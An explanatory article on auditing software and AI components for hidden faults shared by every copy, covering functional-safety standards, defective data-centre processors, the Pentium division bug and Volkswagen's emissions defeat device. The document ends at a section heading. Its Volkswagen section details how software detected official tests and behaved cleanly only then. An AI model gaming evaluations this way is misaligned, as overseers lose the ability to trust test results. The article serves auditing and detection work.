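# Auditing AI components for hidden faults shared by every deployed copy

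## What latent systematic failures are and why identical copies share them

A latent systematic failure is an undiscovered failure that a component's design, code, training or operating procedure makes certain under some condition. It usually goes unnoticed because the condition is rare. The concept belongs to functional safety, the branch of engineering concerned with injury and damage from malfunctioning control equipment. It matters most for software and trained models because they are built once and then copied, whereas a factory makes each brake disc separately, with its own small flaws. If one car's braking software misreads a sensor at thirty degrees below zero, every car with that version misreads the sensor at that temperature. Inspecting a thousand of these cars in a warm garage reveals no more about the fault than inspecting one.

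Most of the vocabulary comes from two series of standards. IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), is the basic standard for electrical and electronic safety systems in all industries. ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), adapts it to road vehicles. Before safety functions ran on programmable equipment, safety engineers focused mainly on random hardware failures. Their focus shifted to systematic failures as software took over, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), India's identical edition of an ISO and IEC technical report. The current edition of IEC 61508 is the second, published in 2010. The third is expected in early 2027, according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. Its draft vocabulary, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable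 electronic safety-related systems* (2025), adds definitions for artificial intelligence.

### Faults, failures and common causes

*ISO 26262 Definitions*, a glossary of the standard by the software vendor Ansys, defines a fault as an "abnormal condition that can cause an element or an item to fail". An element can be a whole system, a single hardware part or a unit of software. A failure is the event of losing some or all of the ability to perform a function as required. Mariani (2023), in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, gives the IEC 61508 definition, which also covers operation "in any way other than as required". Both definitions of failure depend on what the function requires, so a program can match its specification exactly and still fail if the specification is wrong.

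Suppose a controller counts hundredths of a second in a signed 32-bit field. After 2^31 hundredths, a little under 249 days without a restart, the count jumps to a large negative number and the controller shuts down. The undersized field is the fault. The negative count is an error, the ISO 26262 term for a discrepancy between a computed value and the correct one. The shutdown is the failure, and 249 days without a restart is the trigger condition, the circumstance under which the fault causes the failure. Until then the fault is latent, meaning that it is present but has not yet had a visible effect or been detected. Every unit (deployed copy of the controller) has the fault from the first day, so the whole fleet (all the units together) has it too.

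If a capacitor in the controller had worn out instead, the result would have been a random hardware failure. ISO 26262 defines this as a failure that can occur at an unpredictable time in the life of a hardware element but follows a probability distribution. EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, defines it as the result of one or more degradation mechanisms in the hardware. Engineers can't tell which capacitor will fail next, but they can predict the rate across a large number of capacitors well enough to state it in failures per billion hours.

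A systematic failure, in the IEC wording that the Bureau of Indian Standards reproduces, is "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", and only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures, the documentation or some similar factor can eliminate it. Replacing the controller fixes a worn capacitor but not the timer, because the new controller has the same undersized field. Requiring operators to restart the controller every month does prevent the shutdown, because it changes the operating procedure. The IADC Lexicon, a glossary for the drilling industry, notes that random failures may have a predictable rate, while systematic failures occur in a deterministic way, which means they happen every time the trigger condition holds.

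Copying turns such a fault into a common-cause failure. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the vocabulary volume of ISO 26262, defines this as the failure of two or more elements "resulting directly from a single specific event or root cause". If the elements also fail in the same manner, it is a common mode failure. In one of ISO's examples, two processors run in lockstep and a comparator checks their outputs against each other every cycle. The comparator misses a failure only if both processors fail in exactly the same way. Two copies of the faulty timer, started together, overflow on the same cycle to the same wrong number, so the comparator detects no difference.

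Duplication therefore protects against wear far better than against design faults. If two units fail independently, each once in a thousand demands, they fail together once in a million. If all the failures have one shared cause, the units fail together once in a thousand, and the backup adds no protection. Engineers call the share of failures that come from a common cause the beta factor. ISO's definition concerns elements within one vehicle system, but the reasoning extends to a fleet. Two processors in one car receive the same input at the same moment, whereas two cars usually meet the trigger condition on different days and in different places. Failures from a shared fault are therefore scattered across the fleet, and each looks like an isolated glitch to the car's owner.

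### Why deterministic software still has a failure rate

Engineers have disputed for decades whether to treat that scatter as chance. To those who object, probability seems not to apply, because a program given the same input in the same state returns the same output, so it either fails on a particular input or does not.

The standards largely reflect this view. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) points out that they set no probabilistic targets for software because software fails systematically. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) restates the objection for AI, arguing that measuring software safety through random failures is "technically infeasible" and does not help uncover the design issues that cause systematic failures.

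A contributor to *The First 50 Years of Software Reliability Engineering* (2019), a history with first-person accounts, remembers hearing this objection when the field was new, and remembers contractors who insisted that their software did not fail at all. He answers that most software has so many possible inputs that engineers can treat failures as a random process, even though each failure has a definite cause.

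*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) formalizes this using a deterministic program P, a distribution D over its inputs that reflects real use, and a yes-or-no property φ that each output should have. The failure set contains every input x for which φ(P(x)) = 0. The operational reliability is the probability that φ(P(x)) = 1 when x is drawn from D. The failure rate per operation is one minus the reliability, which equals the probability that D assigns to the failure set. The failure set stays fixed until somebody changes the program, so the only randomness is in which inputs are drawn from D.

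A program's failure rate depends on both its code and how it is used. The controller's timer never fails if every customer restarts the controller weekly, but it fails in every unit if the same code runs a pipeline all year without a restart.

*Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (2015) extends the model over time. Each error in the code produces its own sequence of failures as random inputs arrive. The gaps between these failures are independent of one another and may follow any distribution. When many such sequences run together and each contributes only a little, their sum approaches a Poisson process with a constant rate λ, so the chance of no failure in a period of length t is e^(−λt). Engineers use the same formula for worn capacitors, but for software it holds for only one version at a time, because a change to the code changes λ.

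This reply does not answer the whole objection. The simplest statistical model of software treats its operations as a Bernoulli process, a series of independent trials with the same probability of failure. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, responded to two critics who had called such modelling "flawed", arguing that their examples did not meet the conditions for modelling any process this way. This defends the mathematics, but it also shows how much a claimed failure rate depends on those conditions. If one input makes the next more likely, or if the program's state carries over between operations, the simple model may not apply. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, still described using statistics to evaluate safety-related software as controversial.

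The objectors are also right that a rate does not identify a cause. A team that knows its program fails once in a million operations knows whether to release it and how much testing would have been enough to reveal the fault, but not yet which line to change. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* goes further and calls the distinction between random and systematic failures "very misleading" because it obscures the need to treat both probabilistically. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* keeps the distinction but estimates the probability that a remaining systematic fault becomes active, and uses that estimate to argue that the system meets its target. This seems the better approach for learned components, since some faults very probably remain in them after all reasonable efforts to remove them.

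### Sampling units and sampling conditions

How an auditor should spend a testing budget depends on whether a defect is in some units or all of them. Suppose 1% of 10,000 physical units are defective and a test always exposes the defect. An auditor who tests 300 units at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one defective unit, because the probability that all 300 are sound is about 0.99^300, or 0.05. Random sampling also suits some computing hardware, since defective processor cores differ from unit to unit.

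Now suppose all 10,000 copies share a fault that is triggered once in a million operations. The auditor again picks 300 units and runs each once, on inputs typical of real use. The chance of seeing a failure is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^300, or about 0.0003. Running one copy 300 times gives the same chance, because the copies are interchangeable and only the number of independently chosen inputs matters. If all 300 copies run on the same input, the chance drops to one in a million, because a deterministic program returns the same answer every time.

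To reach 95% confidence of seeing at least one failure, the auditor needs a number of operations n for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05, where p is the failure rate per operation. For small p this gives n ≈ 3/p, so a fault that appears once in a million operations takes about three million tests. (Formal sample-size results deal with the harder case of a sample much too small for this.)

If each of a fleet's 10,000 units performs 1,000 operations a day, the fleet passes three million operations in a little over seven hours. It performs 10 million a day and fails about ten times. Yet any one unit fails on average once in a thousand days, or nearly three years. A manufacturer who deals with owners one at a time may take the day's ten failures for unrelated complaints. The pattern shows only when somebody adds up both the failures and the exposure, which is the amount of use during which they occurred.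 Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, suggest measuring exposure for AI in calls to the algorithm, or in miles for autonomous vehicles, since calendar time is a poor measure of how much a system has done.

The auditor must therefore sample conditions rather than units. An auditor who knows the conditions well can also use a far smaller sample. Suppose that the fault occurs only in heavy rain, that one operation in a thousand takes place in heavy rain, and that one in a thousand of those fails. The overall rate is still one in a million, but an auditor who tests only in heavy rain needs about 3,000 operations for the same 95%. An auditor who doesn't think to test in heavy rain can run the component on every unit in the fleet for years without finding the fault.

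### What learned components add

A learned component, such as a language model or a neural network that detects pedestrians, gets its behaviour from training on data. Its maker copies it as exactly as any other software, so the arithmetic above applies to it too. But it lacks several things that help engineers find faults in ordinary code.

| | Physical part | Conventional program | Learned component |
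|---|---|---|---|
| Typical source of a fault | Wear, damage or a defect from the factory | A mistake in requirements, design or code | Training data, choice of model or training procedure |
| Units with the fault | Some | All copies of the version | All copies of the version |
| Standard to test against | Drawings and tolerances | A written specification | Examples, with no complete specification |
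| Guide to the conditions worth testing | Load, temperature, age | Requirements and branches in the code | Knowledge of the world in which it will run |
| Same input, second run | Almost the same result | Normally the same output | Sometimes a different output |
| Reach of a repair | One unit | The changed code and what depends on it | Potentially any behaviour |

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) concludes that the standard's existing recommendations for failure analysis apply to machine learning despite these differences. It accepts that machine learning has its own kinds of fault, in the network's topology, the learning algorithm or the training set, but argues that they all lead to the same kind of failure, an incorrect output for some input, and that most conventional software fails in that way too. This is a fair description of the failure a user sees, but the difficulty is in tracing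 the failure back to the fault and showing that a repair has worked.

Testing begins with a statement of what the component should do, but nobody has written a complete one for a learned component. For example, no document defines a pedestrian in terms of pixels. The Bureau of Indian Standards explains that the choice of training data and the measure of error that training tries to minimise take the place of the specification. The requirements are then implicit in thousands or millions of examples, so a tester cannot trace a given behaviour to any one statement.

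Because the training data determine a model's behaviour, they can also determine its faults. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021) distinguishes three errors that the learning process introduces. The chosen family of models may contain no function close enough to the right one. The training set is only a sample, so it may lead even a perfect learning procedure to the wrong member of the family. The procedure may also stop at a solution that is not the best available for that training set. A programmer can introduce a fault anywhere, but training is especially prone to faults in rare cases. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards, when developers add more of the examples they see most often, they can steer a model away from behaviour that is infrequent but real. Infrequent cases are also where a latent fault is most likely to escape a test.

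A tester can read ordinary code to decide how to group its inputs. If the program treats temperatures below zero separately, the code contains a branch for them, and the tester tries a value on each side. ISO 26262 includes a measure for this called branch coverage, which is the percentage of branches that a test executes. In a typical neural network, nearly every input passes through the same multiplications and additions, so a single test can execute almost all of the code while revealing almost nothing about other inputs. The structure of the software no longer matches the structure of the problem, and many established test techniques become less efficient or stop working.

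Repeated runs on the same input may also give different results. Many models are deterministic and only seem unpredictable because their environment is so complex, but language models commonly choose each word at random from a probability distribution. For such a system, a probability of failure p(x) for each input x replaces the failure set, and the overall failure rate is the average of p(x) over the inputs that users send. When x is one fixed query and the failure is a specified behaviour, p(x) is that query's elicitation probability. A tester learns little from one harmless answer to a dangerous query, because if p(x) is 0.01, an average of 99 in 100 answers will be harmless.

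The effects of a repair are also harder to contain. Engineers of conventional safety software usually design safeguards not to interfere with one another, so they can verify each one separately. Developers who add training data to address one risk may disturb the model's handling of another, and they cannot isolate the effect of either set of data. Evidence from the old version is therefore less reliable after a model update than after a small change to ordinary code. Even without an update, a change in the inputs can trigger a fault already in the model. Hong and colleagues attribute many prediction errors to distribution shift, a difference between the operating environment and the training data.

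Existing standards only partly help with these problems. The Bureau of Indian Standards sorts AI technology into three classes: one that engineers can develop and review under existing functional safety standards, one that needs additional methods, and one for which no known methods reduce the risk enough. It expects most deep learning models to fall into the second or third class. Ladkin argues that the techniques in IEC 61508 do not handle black-box software whose internal structure and operation are hard to analyze.

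### Three ways of looking

Auditors can sample a component's behaviour before release, monitor it in use, or examine its internals and history. Sampling before release exposes no customer to the fault, but n operations without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 3/n, and only under conditions like those in the test. The fault in Volkswagen's diesel software, for example, appeared only outside the test.

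Monitoring covers far more use than any laboratory could match, under the conditions that customers actually meet. The drawback is that customers suffer the failures first. Developers can limit this harm with a canary release, which sends an update to a small part of the fleet for observation before the rest receive it. Monitoring also depends on somebody recognising the failure. A bystander can see that something has gone wrong when a Waymo robotaxi drives past a stopped school bus, but when the Epic sepsis model gives a low risk score to a hospital patient who later falls ill, the staff may never connect the two.

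Examination can find a fault without the trigger condition occurring. An engineer who reads the controller's code can spot the undersized field in an afternoon, while a test at normal speed would take 249 days. Examining a trained model is harder because its numerical weights cannot be read like instructions, so auditors have to combine partial views of its internal activity with records of its training data and of changes made to it. To find out how well this works, researchers have deliberately put faults into models and had auditors look for them.

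## Faulty processor cores in data centres: defects that differ from unit to unit

Silent data corruption occurs when a computer produces a wrong result but the program finishes normally and the system logs record no error. One cause is a manufacturing defect in a processor chip. A server chip usually contains many cores, each of which runs its own instructions, and a defect may ruin one core while the others work perfectly. Because these defects differ from chip to chip, testing many units is the right way to find them. Data-centre operators have now tested millions of machines, but the work is slow and incomplete even though the method suits this kind of defect.

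### How Google, Meta and Alibaba found bad cores

Google's engineers noticed the problem in 2016 or 2017, according to *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025). A large data-analysis application had given wrong answers because a few processors failed on rarely used instructions (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population*, 2023). *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) called such cores "mercurial" and reported a few of them per several thousand machines. The newsletter SRE Weekly (*Issue #273*) quotes one of the paper's cases, in which a core made a mistake when encrypting data and the reverse mistake when decrypting it. The data came back intact on that core but as gibberish on a different one, so an engineer who checked the encryption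 by reversing it on the same core would have missed the fault.

At Meta, the first sign of a faulty processor was a database with missing rows. Engineers traced the loss to a processor that computed 1.1 to the 53rd power as 0 instead of 156.24, according to *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (Dixit, Boyle and colleagues, 2022). Meta then tested hundreds of thousands of machines and found hundreds of bad processors. Dixit and colleagues put the rate at about one device in a thousand.

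The most exact count comes from Alibaba, where Wang and colleagues tested more than a million processors in 28 data centres over 32 months, using 633 test programs from the chip manufacturer. They found that 361 processors per million corrupted data silently, and the manufacturer confirmed each one. Google's later estimate is higher, at about 1,000 chips per million, ranging from 318 to 1,857 across eleven server platforms. Mitra and colleagues call these platform figures a lower bound. The two companies used different tests on different chips, and both acknowledge that their tests miss some defects.

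At Alibaba's rate, an auditor who tests 300 processors has about a 10% chance of including a bad one. For a 95% chance of finding one, the auditor would need to test about 8,300, with a test that detects every defect. But a sample of that size only shows that bad processors exist. An operator who wants to remove them has to keep testing every processor in the fleet, because some become defective after installation. In one experiment at Meta, engineers ran the same computation on a device once a day, and the computation first failed after six months.

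### Temperature, instructions and data

A faulty core usually gives correct results. One of Alibaba's faulty processors failed a particular test only above 59 °C, which is well within the normal working range. It idled at about 45 °C, and several days of testing below 59 °C produced no errors. In six of the 27 processors that Wang and colleagues studied closely, the error rate rose exponentially with temperature.

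This dependence on temperature made some test results hard to interpret. One core failed only when the other cores were busy. Those cores shared its cooling but not its defective part, and their work heated it. Another processor failed a test only when a more demanding test had run just before and warmed the chip. Errors on one processor became rarer after an update to the test software, because the new version ran more efficiently and produced less heat.

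Errors also depend on which instructions a program uses. On two processors, the engineers suspected an instruction that calculates the arctangent, because every test that used it could reproduce the errors and every other test passed. But on another processor, only two of the seven tests that used a defective instruction failed. Failing tests typically used the defective instruction several orders of magnitude more often than passing ones.

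Some defects also depend on the numbers involved. Dixit and colleagues illustrate this with a processor that correctly multiplies 3 by 5 but gives 10 for 3 times 4, so a test that omits the second calculation would miss the defect. In Alibaba's tests on 64-bit floating-point numbers, 99.9% of the errors changed the result by less than 0.02%. An application that only checks whether a result is plausible will accept most of these errors.

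Operators have to test every unit and choose the test conditions carefully. In one Alibaba environment with tens of thousands of processors, 560 of the 633 test programs never found an error. Wang and colleagues built a tool called Farron that gives more time to tests that have found defects before and heats the cores during testing. It cut the average round of testing from ten and a half hours to about one, and found more of the known errors on the six faulty processors in the trial. This is good evidence that Farron can find defects resembling earlier ones, but it shows less about unfamiliar defects, which might be caught by a test that has never found an error before.

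### Meta's two screening methods

Meta uses one method to test machines that are out of service and another for machines doing live work. The first, Fleetscanner, runs when a server is due for a software upgrade, a new installation or a repair, after Meta has moved its work elsewhere. Fleetscanner picks tests to suit the type of machine and the time available, runs them with known inputs, and compares the outputs with reference values. Meta quarantines and investigates any machine that fails, and returns the rest to work.

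The second, Ripple, runs on servers while they handle users' requests. Engineers shorten the tests to fractions of a second. They then run each type of work with and without the tests to measure the slowdown, and limit which tests may run and on how many cores. Ripple then runs permanently across the fleet, doing more or less testing as the load allows. When engineers discover a new kind of defect, they can test the whole fleet for it within a couple of weeks, without waiting for each machine's next maintenance.

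| | Fleetscanner | Ripple |
|---|---|---|
| State of the machine | Out of service | Doing live work |
| Average length of a test | About a minute | About 0.04 seconds |
| Number of tests | 68 million over the tool's lifetime | 2.5 billion a month |
| Share of all detected defects that it found | 93% | 77% |
| Share that only it found | 23% | 7% |
| Time to find the 70% that both found | About 6 months | About 15 days |

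Ripple is much faster, but it cannot replace Fleetscanner, because almost a quarter of the defects were found only by Fleetscanner's longer and more intrusive tests. The 7% that only Ripple found came from cores that failed when they switched frequently between test instructions and ordinary work, which a long uninterrupted test does not reproduce. The percentages apply to one family of processor defects, and Dixit and colleagues found a different split for others. The percentages also count only defects that at least one tool detected, so 93% is not the chance that Fleetscanner finds a given bad core.

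### Telling a bad chip from a bad program

Operators find only some defective machines through screening. On one Google platform, tests before deployment found 12% of them, later tests found 29%, and checks that software engineers built into their services found 10%. Crashes, hangs and other signs of trouble revealed the remaining 49%. At Alibaba, tests before production found about 90% of the bad processors. The two companies' figures are not directly comparable, because Alibaba counted only silent corruption that its tests detected, whereas Google counted machines with any kind of defect, however it found them.

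Mitra and colleagues describe a rule for telling whether a bad chip or a software bug is causing crashes in the kernel, the central part of the operating system. Google suspects a core if at least 80% of a machine's kernel crashes occur on it, with five or more crashes in 30 days, in at least three different kernel functions. The rule relies on the fact that a physical defect usually affects one place on the chip but disturbs whatever software runs there, while a software bug tends to cause crashes in the same function on any core. Further tests confirmed silent corruption in more than 70% of the cores that the rule picked out, while fewer than 10% showed none. The remaining cases were unclear.

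Finding the physical cause of a defect is harder. Google sends fewer than a tenth of its defective chips back to the makers for analysis, choosing those that seem most informative. The makers could not reproduce the fault in 36% of these cases. They often cannot run Google's full workloads, so they repeat their own factory tests, sometimes under harsher conditions, and the chip passes again.

### When a bad chip helps to train a model

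A single defective chip can do far more damage when thousands of chips work on one calculation, as they do in training a large language model. Meta used up to 16,000 Nvidia graphics processors to train Llama 3, according to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026). The study simulated faults in the circuits of a data-centre graphics processor, because errors can still escape from unprotected parts of the chip.

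Google added checks to thousands of training jobs. On accelerators (specialised AI chips) it knew were defective, the median rate was 916,000 wrong outputs per billion chip-hours of checking, or about one every 1,100 hours. If one chip in a thousand is defective, a job on 16,000 chips includes about 16 bad ones. At the median rate, those chips would together produce a wrong output about every three days. This calculation combines figures for different makers' chips, so it only gives a sense of scale.

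The effect on the model varies. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) compared identical training on known faulty and healthy machines, using software that made the computations repeatable so that any difference came from the hardware. Errors occurred unevenly over time, in a pattern that differed between faulty machines. Most models fine-tuned on faulty machines performed about as well as the one from a healthy machine. On some machines, however, the loss (the measure of error that training tries to reduce) suddenly jumped, and in some cases the model's weights became completely corrupted. *TrainSDC* (2026) found that the size of the initial disturbance is a poor guide to the harm, because some large errors fade as training continues while others keep influencing later updates. A jump in the loss warns the developer, but the damage may also stay hidden and leave the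 finished model worse.

In such a case, a defect in one chip has become a fault in every copy of the model. Replacing the chip protects the next training run but does not repair the weights, so the developer has to return to an earlier saved version or retrain. A bad chip that only serves a finished model does less harm, because it affects only the answers it helps to compute. (Copies of a served model can also differ for other reasons, as Anthropic's did in 2025 because of compiler and routing faults.)

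*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) proposes checking each update to the model for signs of corruption and recomputing the latest training step if they appear. This worked on models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, far fewer than the 405 billion of the largest Llama 3. Recomputing would not help if a defective chip repeated its mistake, but Mitra and colleagues consider this a minor concern in complex chips, because their internal state differs between runs. They suggest varying the instructions to make identical errors even less likely.

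Another approach is to remove machines that fail repeatedly. *AIReSim* (Pattabiraman, Patel and Lin, 2026) reports that Meta recorded 466 failures in 54 days of training Llama 3, 78% of them from hardware. The paper describes scoring each server on its recent failures and retiring any server whose score exceeds a limit, since a small proportion of servers cause most of the repeat failures. It calls these failures "systematic" because they recur on the same server, but the word has a different meaning in functional safety.

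### The Pentium division error

Hardware can have design faults too. *SiliFuzz* (2021), which describes a Google system for testing processors, distinguishes electrical defects, which affect one or several chips, from logic bugs, which affect a whole processor design or one revision of it. The best-known logic bug is the Pentium division error of 1994. Intel's Pentium used a lookup table built into the chip for each step of a division, and five entries that some divisions needed were wrongly set to zero. Because the error was in the design, every chip of the affected versions had it. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 on any of them gave about 1.33374 instead of 1.33382.

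Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, discovered the Pentium division error during a long calculation with prime numbers. Intel estimated that it affected about one in nine billion random divisions. At that rate, a tester would need about 27 billion random divisions for a 95% chance of seeing it, whether on one chip or spread over a thousand. SiliFuzz finds faulty cores by running the same tests on cores in many machines and looking for one that disagrees with the rest. This method would have missed the Pentium error because all the affected chips gave the same wrong answer. To detect it, a tester had to compare their results with those from a different design or an independent calculation.

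In December 1994 Intel offered to replace the affected chips, which worked because the new chips had a corrected table. Another chip of the old version would have made the same mistake. Google can replace a bad core without correcting the design, because a new chip of the same type has only about one chance in a thousand of corrupting data. The important distinction is therefore between faults of design and faults of manufacture, rather than between hardware and software.

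A processor's design can still affect how often manufacturing goes wrong. At Alibaba, the rate of defective processors ranged from 0.082 to 9.29 per 10,000, depending on the design. In about half of the defective processors, the defect affected every core, sometimes even though the cores did not share the faulty part. Wang and colleagues suspect that design and manufacturing both contribute to such cases. Replacing the chip solves the operator's immediate problem, but the same proportion of new chips will be defective until the manufacturer changes the design or the production process.

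## Volkswagen's diesel software: a fault that appeared only outside the test

From 2008 to 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with engine software that recognised the official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during that test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides (NOx), which contribute to smog and respiratory illness, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, a joint announcement with the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Every car with the software had the problem, just as every Pentium with the wrong table made the same division error. Repeating the official test any number of times could not have exposed Volkswagen's software, though enough random divisions would eventually have exposed the Pentium error.

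Volkswagen intended this behaviour, so it met the company's own specification, but it was a fault under the legal requirement, which also covered normal driving.

### How the software recognised a test

For an emissions test, a laboratory puts the car on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. The driver follows a prescribed speed for every second of the test. The main US cycle, FTP-75, lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.77 km. Regulators publish the cycle so that any laboratory can repeat it, and manufacturers therefore know exactly what a test looks like.

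*How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017) reconstructed the software from engine-control code and leaked technical documents. US law calls such a mechanism a defeat device. It has a monitor, which checks whether conditions rule out a test, and a modifier, which changes the engine's behaviour when they do.

The monitor worked by elimination. The software started in test mode if the coolant, fuel and oil were between −50 and 140 °C and the air pressure was at least 795 hectopascals, as they are at almost any ordinary start. It then tracked the distance covered since the car had moved off and compared it at every moment with an upper and a lower limit for each stored test profile. If the car went outside a profile's limits, the software ruled out that profile for the rest of the trip. Once it had ruled out all of them, it switched to its road settings. A car driven at 100 km/h for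 ten minutes, for example, covers 16.7 km, a distance that FTP-75 reaches only near the end of its 31 minutes.

The monitor did not have to be accurate in both directions, because a car that stayed in test mode too long only ran cleaner than Volkswagen intended. General Motors had used the same principle, with a much simpler monitor, in its Cadillacs from 1991 to 1995. Official tests at the time ran with the air conditioning off, so the engine switched to a richer fuel mixture when the air conditioning was on. This fixed a stalling problem but pushed carbon monoxide emissions above the limit.

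Volkswagen's modifier could change several engine settings, including how much exhaust gas the engine recirculated. Recirculating exhaust gas lowers NOx but produces more soot, which wears out the particulate filter. Contag and colleagues cite a complaint in which New York's attorney general said the filter would last only 50,000 miles at normal load, while the rules required 120,000. Turning the emission controls down on the road made the filter last longer.

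### Why more official tests would not have helped

The software almost never caused these cars to exceed the emissions limit on the official test cycle, but it almost always did on most roads. A regulator who ran that cycle, FTP-75, on 3,000 cars would have measured the failure rate in the test very precisely without learning anything about the failure rate on the road.

US rules already required tests of cars in use. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, explain that cars with at least 50,000 miles on them were tested on a dynamometer over the standard cycles. Such tests can find catalysts that wear out too soon, but not a fault that disappears on the dynamometer. Heavy trucks also had to meet emissions limits on the road, but cars did not.

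Adding more standard test cycles would have helped only briefly. The EPA had already added one for aggressive driving and another for driving with the air conditioning on, and Contag and colleagues found profiles for both in Volkswagen's software. The software had no stored profiles in 2006, five in 2007, seven in 2009 and later ten.

### Three cars on the road

The first strong evidence came from tests that the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research organisation, hired West Virginia University to run. European researchers had measured NOx from diesel cars on the road at an average of four to seven times the European limits. The ICCT wanted to show European legislators that low NOx was feasible by testing diesels sold under the stricter US limits, according to a timeline by Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the engineers involved. The work cost about $69,000,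 according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

In spring 2013, Thompson and colleagues drove three diesel cars carrying portable measuring equipment. Their five routes included a Los Angeles motorway, the centres of three Californian cities and a mountain road that climbs about 1,000 metres. They also drove one car between Los Angeles and Seattle, a trip of nearly 4,000 km. The emissions limit was 0.07 grams of NOx per mile, or about 0.043 grams per kilometre.

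| Car | NOx control | Emissions on the five routes | Emissions on the official cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Trap in the exhaust that stores NOx | 15 to 35 times the limit | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit |
| B | Urea injected into the exhaust | 5 to 20 times the limit | 0.016 g/km, just over a third of the limit |
| C | Urea injected into the exhaust | Within the limit, except about 10 times the limit on the mountain road | Not tested |

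The 2014 report did not name the models. After the scandal broke, WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identified the two high emitters as Volkswagens.

Testing two cars would have revealed little about how common worn parts were. If an auditor picks two cars at random and both fail, the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that more than about 22% of such cars would fail, since 0.22² is about 0.05. Testing the same cars both in the laboratory and on the road was far more informative. Both Volkswagens passed the official cycle in California's laboratory, so a broken catalyst could not explain their road results. On the road, car A emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much NOx per kilometre as in the laboratory.

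Other explanations also fitted poorly. One route, through central Los Angeles, was essentially the one engineers had used to develop the original test cycle, yet car A greatly exceeded the limit there too. The official cycle includes a cold start, which usually increases NOx, whereas the road tests began with a warm engine. Car A's NOx rose by 19% to 90% while the particulate filter was burning off soot, far too little to explain a factor of 15.

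Emissions also depended on driving conditions. Car B averaged six times the limit on the long trip but met it on flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h, so it would have passed a short test drive on a level motorway.

The measurements could not show why emissions were high. Urea systems work less well when the exhaust is cool, as it often is in slow traffic. Car C also far exceeded the limit on the mountain road. Thompson and colleagues therefore limited their conclusions to the three cars. Extending the result to the fleet required evidence that the design caused the high emissions.

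### A recall that did not repair the fault

Volkswagen offered a software update through a voluntary recall in December 2014. California tested updated cars, found only a limited improvement, and varied its tests to find out why. Volkswagen's technical explanations did not account for the results.

US prosecutors later alleged that an update had made the deception more effective. In the charges that DieselNet reproduces, Volkswagen engineers changed the software in 2014 to start in road mode and switch to test mode only when it detected a test. They also added recognition of the steering angle, because nobody needs to steer a car on a dynamometer. Volkswagen installed the new function in existing cars through updates and told regulators that the purpose was to improve durability and emissions. Retesting the updated cars on the official cycle alone would have suggested that nothing was wrong.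 (Waymo's software recall, whose effect is disputed, also shows how hard it can be to check a repair.)

Volkswagen admitted to the defeat device on 3 September 2015, after regulators demanded an explanation. It disclosed that all three generations of the engine had a second calibration meant to run only during certification tests, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. On 18 September, the EPA issued a notice of violation covering about 482,000 cars. The later criminal case covered about 590,000 vehicles, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Volkswagen*. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to a $2.8 billion penalty, according to the department's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions*.

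Regulators also changed how they tested. In November, the California Air Resources Board (2015) told Volkswagen it had added screening tests for defeat devices to the standard cycles and had used them on an Audi A6 and a Volkswagen Touareg. A manufacturer cannot store a profile for a test it has never seen, so such screening works best when regulators keep the details secret and change them often.

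### Searching the software

Contag and colleagues then looked for the same mechanism in other versions of the software. They collected 963 firmware images, which are complete copies of an engine controller's software, from Volkswagen's portal for repair shops and from enthusiasts who modify cars. Their tool, CurveDiff, searched each image without running it.

The monitor needs two limits for every test profile, so CurveDiff looked for pairs of calculations that used the same time value as input, read two different curves and compared the results with the same distance value. It then checked whether any published test cycle fell between the two curves. This was much more specific than searching for a suspicious name, and harder for a manufacturer to explain away, because ordinary engine control does not need the distance profile of an official test.

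The tool completed its analysis of 924 images and found a potential defeat device in 406. In 333 of these, at least one test profile was active. The researchers also confirmed in 247 images that the test signal changed the settings for exhaust gas recirculation. A typical search took under two minutes, which they estimate is at least a hundred times faster than a dynamometer test. Four images for the Volkswagen Passat, apparently released on 3 December 2014, also checked the steering and cancelled test mode for some profiles if the wheel stayed more than 20 degrees from centre for about a second.

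The 406 images do not show what share of cars had the device, because the collection was not a random sample and one image may run in many cars. CurveDiff also finds only one kind of mechanism. It would have missed a simpler device that the same researchers found by hand in a Fiat 500X, because that device used no distance profiles. The device reduced the cleaning of the NOx trap 1,600 seconds after the engine started, when most official tests are over. Road tests gave investigators the reason to examine the software, and examining it worked well once they knew what to look for.

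### Europe's road tests and sequential sampling

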